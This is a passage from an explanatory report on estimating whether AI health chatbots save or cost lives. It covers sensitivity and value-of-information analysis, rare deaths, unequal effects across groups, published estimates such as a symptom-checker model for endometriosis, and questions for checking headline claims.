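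A small version is easy to check by hand. Suppose g is 70%, 80% or 90%; the share prompted is 10%, 20% or 30%; and the share deterred is 1%, 3% or 8%. If each input's three values are equally likely and the inputs are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Across these, the net change in people getting timely care ranges from −1,240 to +1,660 per million questions and averages +160. It is positive in 17 of the 27 (63%).

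The 63% is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs. The inputs may also be correlated. If a company makes its chatbot more cautious, for example, it will probably prompt more people to seek care and deter fewer, but also cause more needless visits. A simulation that draws these inputs independently will include combinations that no real product would produce.

To see which input matters most, researchers fix one at each of its values and average over the others.

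| Input | Values | Average net change at each value | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would go anyway | 70%, 80%, 90% | +640, +160, −320 | 107 |
| Prompted | 10%, 20%, 30% | −240, +160, +560 | 80 |
| Deterred | 1%, 3%, 8% | +640, +320, −480 | 160 |

The last column comes from value-of-information analysis, which measures how much better a decision would be if researchers knew an input exactly. Suppose a health service must decide whether to promote the chatbot to people who would ask it a million symptom questions. On present evidence it should, because the average is positive. If a study showed that the chatbot deters 8%, the service would drop the plan and avoid an expected loss of 480 people. That result has a one-in-three chance, so knowing the deterrence rate is worth 480 / 3 = 160 people. With these ranges, deterrence is the input most worth measuring.

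The number of questions matters for deciding how much to spend on the problem, but knowing it exactly would not improve this decision, because doubling it doubles the total without changing its sign. A randomised study that recorded people's plans before they saw the answer could measure all three inputs in the table. Such a study would be worth at most about 209 people per million questions, which is the value of knowing all three inputs exactly.

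*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* applies full simulation to an AI tool that helps clinicians detect weak hearts. Its researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 patients each, and the tool was cost-effective in 79.5% of the simulations at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY. The researchers could draw on a trial of the tool, whereas a simulation of chatbot advice would have to rely more on judgement.

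### Rare deaths and small gains

A few severe harms can cancel many small benefits. If a million users each gain 0.0002 QALYs, or less than two hours of full health, the total gain is 200 QALYs. Ten deaths that each take away 20 years of healthy life would cancel it. A questionnaire could hardly detect a gain of two hours, and almost no trial could detect one death per 100,000 users.

A study with no deaths can't rule out a substantial death rate. If an event doesn't occur among n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A trial with 10,000 users and no deaths caused by the advice is therefore compatible with as many as 300 deaths per million users, or 6,000 QALYs lost. Researchers should include that possibility in the simulation instead of entering a death rate of zero. Case reports can suggest which severe harms to include.

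Small harms add up too. If 200,000 people each spend one day worrying after a false alarm, and the worry lowers their quality of life by 10% that day, they lose about 55 QALYs in total, nearly as much as the 64 QALYs gained from timely care in the example.

Some people will reject the idea that enough saved hours can make up for a death. A sum of QALYs can't settle that disagreement, so an estimate should also give the number of deaths caused and prevented.

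### Who gains and who loses

The share of people who would seek emergency care without a chatbot depends heavily on their access to care, so the same chatbot can help one group and harm another. Suppose there are 10,000 emergencies among people with good access, 90% of whom would seek care anyway, and 10,000 among people with poor access, 60% of whom would. If the chatbot prompts 20% of those who would not have sought care and deters 3% of those who would have, 70 fewer people in the first group get timely care and 620 more in the second group do. But people with poor access may be unable to act on good advice. If the chatbot prompts only 5% of those in the second group who would not have sought care, that group's gain shrinks to 20 people, and 50 fewer people get timely care across both groups.

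The potential benefit may be greatest in poorer countries. Evidence Action argues in *AI Access Initiative publishes opportunity analysis on direct-to-consumer health chatbots* that half the world lacks essential health services and that the obstacle is often knowing when to seek care. But knowing when to seek care helps only where there is a clinic to go to. OpenAI says that people in underserved rural communities in the United States send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, but it is unknown how many of those people then reach a doctor.

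People with less education may have the most to gain, but they use AI least. Parikh and colleagues report that 73% of US adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use it, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. The Sichuan researchers found no spillover to patients without the chatbot and conclude that unequal access to AI may lead directly to unequal benefits.

Low health literacy could also make the advice itself worse. Hua and colleagues cite a 2006 report that found 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. People who find medical information difficult may leave out an important symptom or fail to notice that an answer doesn't fit their situation. Under the rough standard above, if 80% would seek care anyway, a rise in under-triage from 13% to 25% for this group would turn a net benefit into a net harm.

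Age complicates the total because older people have more emergencies but fewer years left to lose. An estimate in QALYs could show a net gain from advice that helped a few people in their twenties and killed a larger number in their eighties. Researchers should therefore report results by age group as well as in total.

### Updating the estimate

When a company changes its model, researchers can repeat the vignette tests within days and adjust the shares prompted and deterred, keeping the other inputs until better data arrive. The example's figures of 20% prompted and 3% deterred are what we would expect if the chatbot under-triaged 13% of emergencies and 23% of people followed advice that conflicted with their plans. If a new model halved under-triage to 6.5%, it would prompt 21.5% and deter 1.5%, and the net gain would rise from 320 people to about 620.

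Users may also come to trust a better model more. Under the same assumptions, greater trust enlarges the net effect, whether it is beneficial or harmful. More trust may also make people less likely to check the model's answers with anyone else, which would increase the harm from its remaining errors.

The counterfactual also changes, though more slowly. As asking AI about symptoms becomes normal, people who lose access to one chatbot will increasingly turn to another. An estimate for a single product then measures only its advantage over its rivals. Estimating the effect of AI as a whole still requires knowing what people would do without any chatbot, which gets harder to observe each year. Researchers can record people's other sources of advice now and use those records in later estimates.

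### Published estimates

There appears to be no published estimate of the net health effect of general-purpose chatbots. This is less surprising given how little is known about older services. The NHS Health Economics Unit says that even the NHS 111 advice line still needs more evidence on its cost-effectiveness.

The closest published figure is for one disease and one app. Flo Health, which makes a menstrual health app, funded a 2026 model of its symptom checker for endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. According to Femtech World, the model compared the checker plus usual care with usual care alone over 40 years. In the model, the checker cut the average time to diagnosis by 4.36 years, from about seven. Flo Health equates this to about 18 extra days of healthy life, or 0.05 QALYs. Flo Health's *Can digital tools, like a symptom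 checker, shorten the time to endometriosis* puts the total benefit to society at $10,089 per person.

The model's important inputs are assumptions. *The dietary axis of endometriosis prevention*, a review that discusses the model, notes that the researchers did not observe how effective the checker was in real use and that six of the ten authors declared an affiliation with the company. According to Flo Health, the checker is most valuable when its accuracy is above 70%, more than 45% of users follow its advice, and the evaluation covers at least ten years.

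The 4.36-year reduction in delay looks optimistic, since it would remove 62% of an average seven-year wait. If users had only one chance to act on the advice, at least 62% would have to do so, even if acting led to an immediate diagnosis. Repeated use could lower the share who need to act each time. But much of the usual delay may occur after a woman first sees a doctor, and an app can shorten that part only if doctors respond differently. A trial could measure the reduction in delay directly.

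If a QALY is worth $100,000, 18 healthy days are worth about $4,900, so more than half of the $10,089 figure must come from savings such as lower medical costs.

Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* roughly modelled many AI health organisations in late 2025 for the funder Coefficient Giving. Their estimated cost-effectiveness varied more than 1,000-fold. Tools meant to change patients' behaviour looked weak because their effects were modest and faded, and they cost a lot per user. The cost problem hardly applies to a free chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use, but its effects may also be modest and fade. In the models, reaching more patients often mattered more than diagnosing them more accurately. The break-even example gives a similar result, since the benefit depends on how many people would otherwise go without care.

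### Checking a claim of lives saved or lost

A reader can test most headline claims with a few questions:

- Did anyone measure deaths or illness, or only visits, intentions or wrong answers?
- What would the same people have done without AI?
- Does the figure subtract losses from gains, or count only one of them?
- How many people asked, and what share of them acted on the answer?
- Which inputs are assumptions, and does the sign survive reasonable changes to them?
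- Which product and version does the claim cover, and who paid for the work?

InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical news site, reported that ChatGPT Health gave inaccurate triage advice in more than half of the cases in a test, and that its failure to send emergencies to hospital gave people a false sense of security that could cost them their lives. The test used written cases and no patients, so it could not show how the advice affected people. The proportion is also wrong, because 80% of the answers across all the cases were acceptable, and the figure of just over half applies to four emergency vignettes. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* avoids this mistake by reporting the same test's results separately for each level of urgency.

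Optimistic claims need the same checks. A post in *Dr Bot*, a discussion on the global health forum HIFA, predicts that AI will perhaps help save millions of lives over the next few years. Suppose that the break-even example is accurate, and that timely care prevents one death for every 20 extra people who get it. A million symptom questions would then save 16 lives, and saving a million lives would take 62.5 billion questions. If 8 million people a day, a fifth of the 40 million who ask ChatGPT about healthcare, each asked it one question about a symptom, reaching that total would take about 21 years.

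The forum post concerns a different situation, in which a sick child is far from a clinic and the mother can start treatment with a homemade solution of sugar and salt. Few such children would otherwise get timely care, and the treatment costs almost nothing, so each question could save far more lives than in the example. To support the prediction, someone would need to count how many parents in that position have a phone, ask a chatbot, and give the solution when they otherwise would not.
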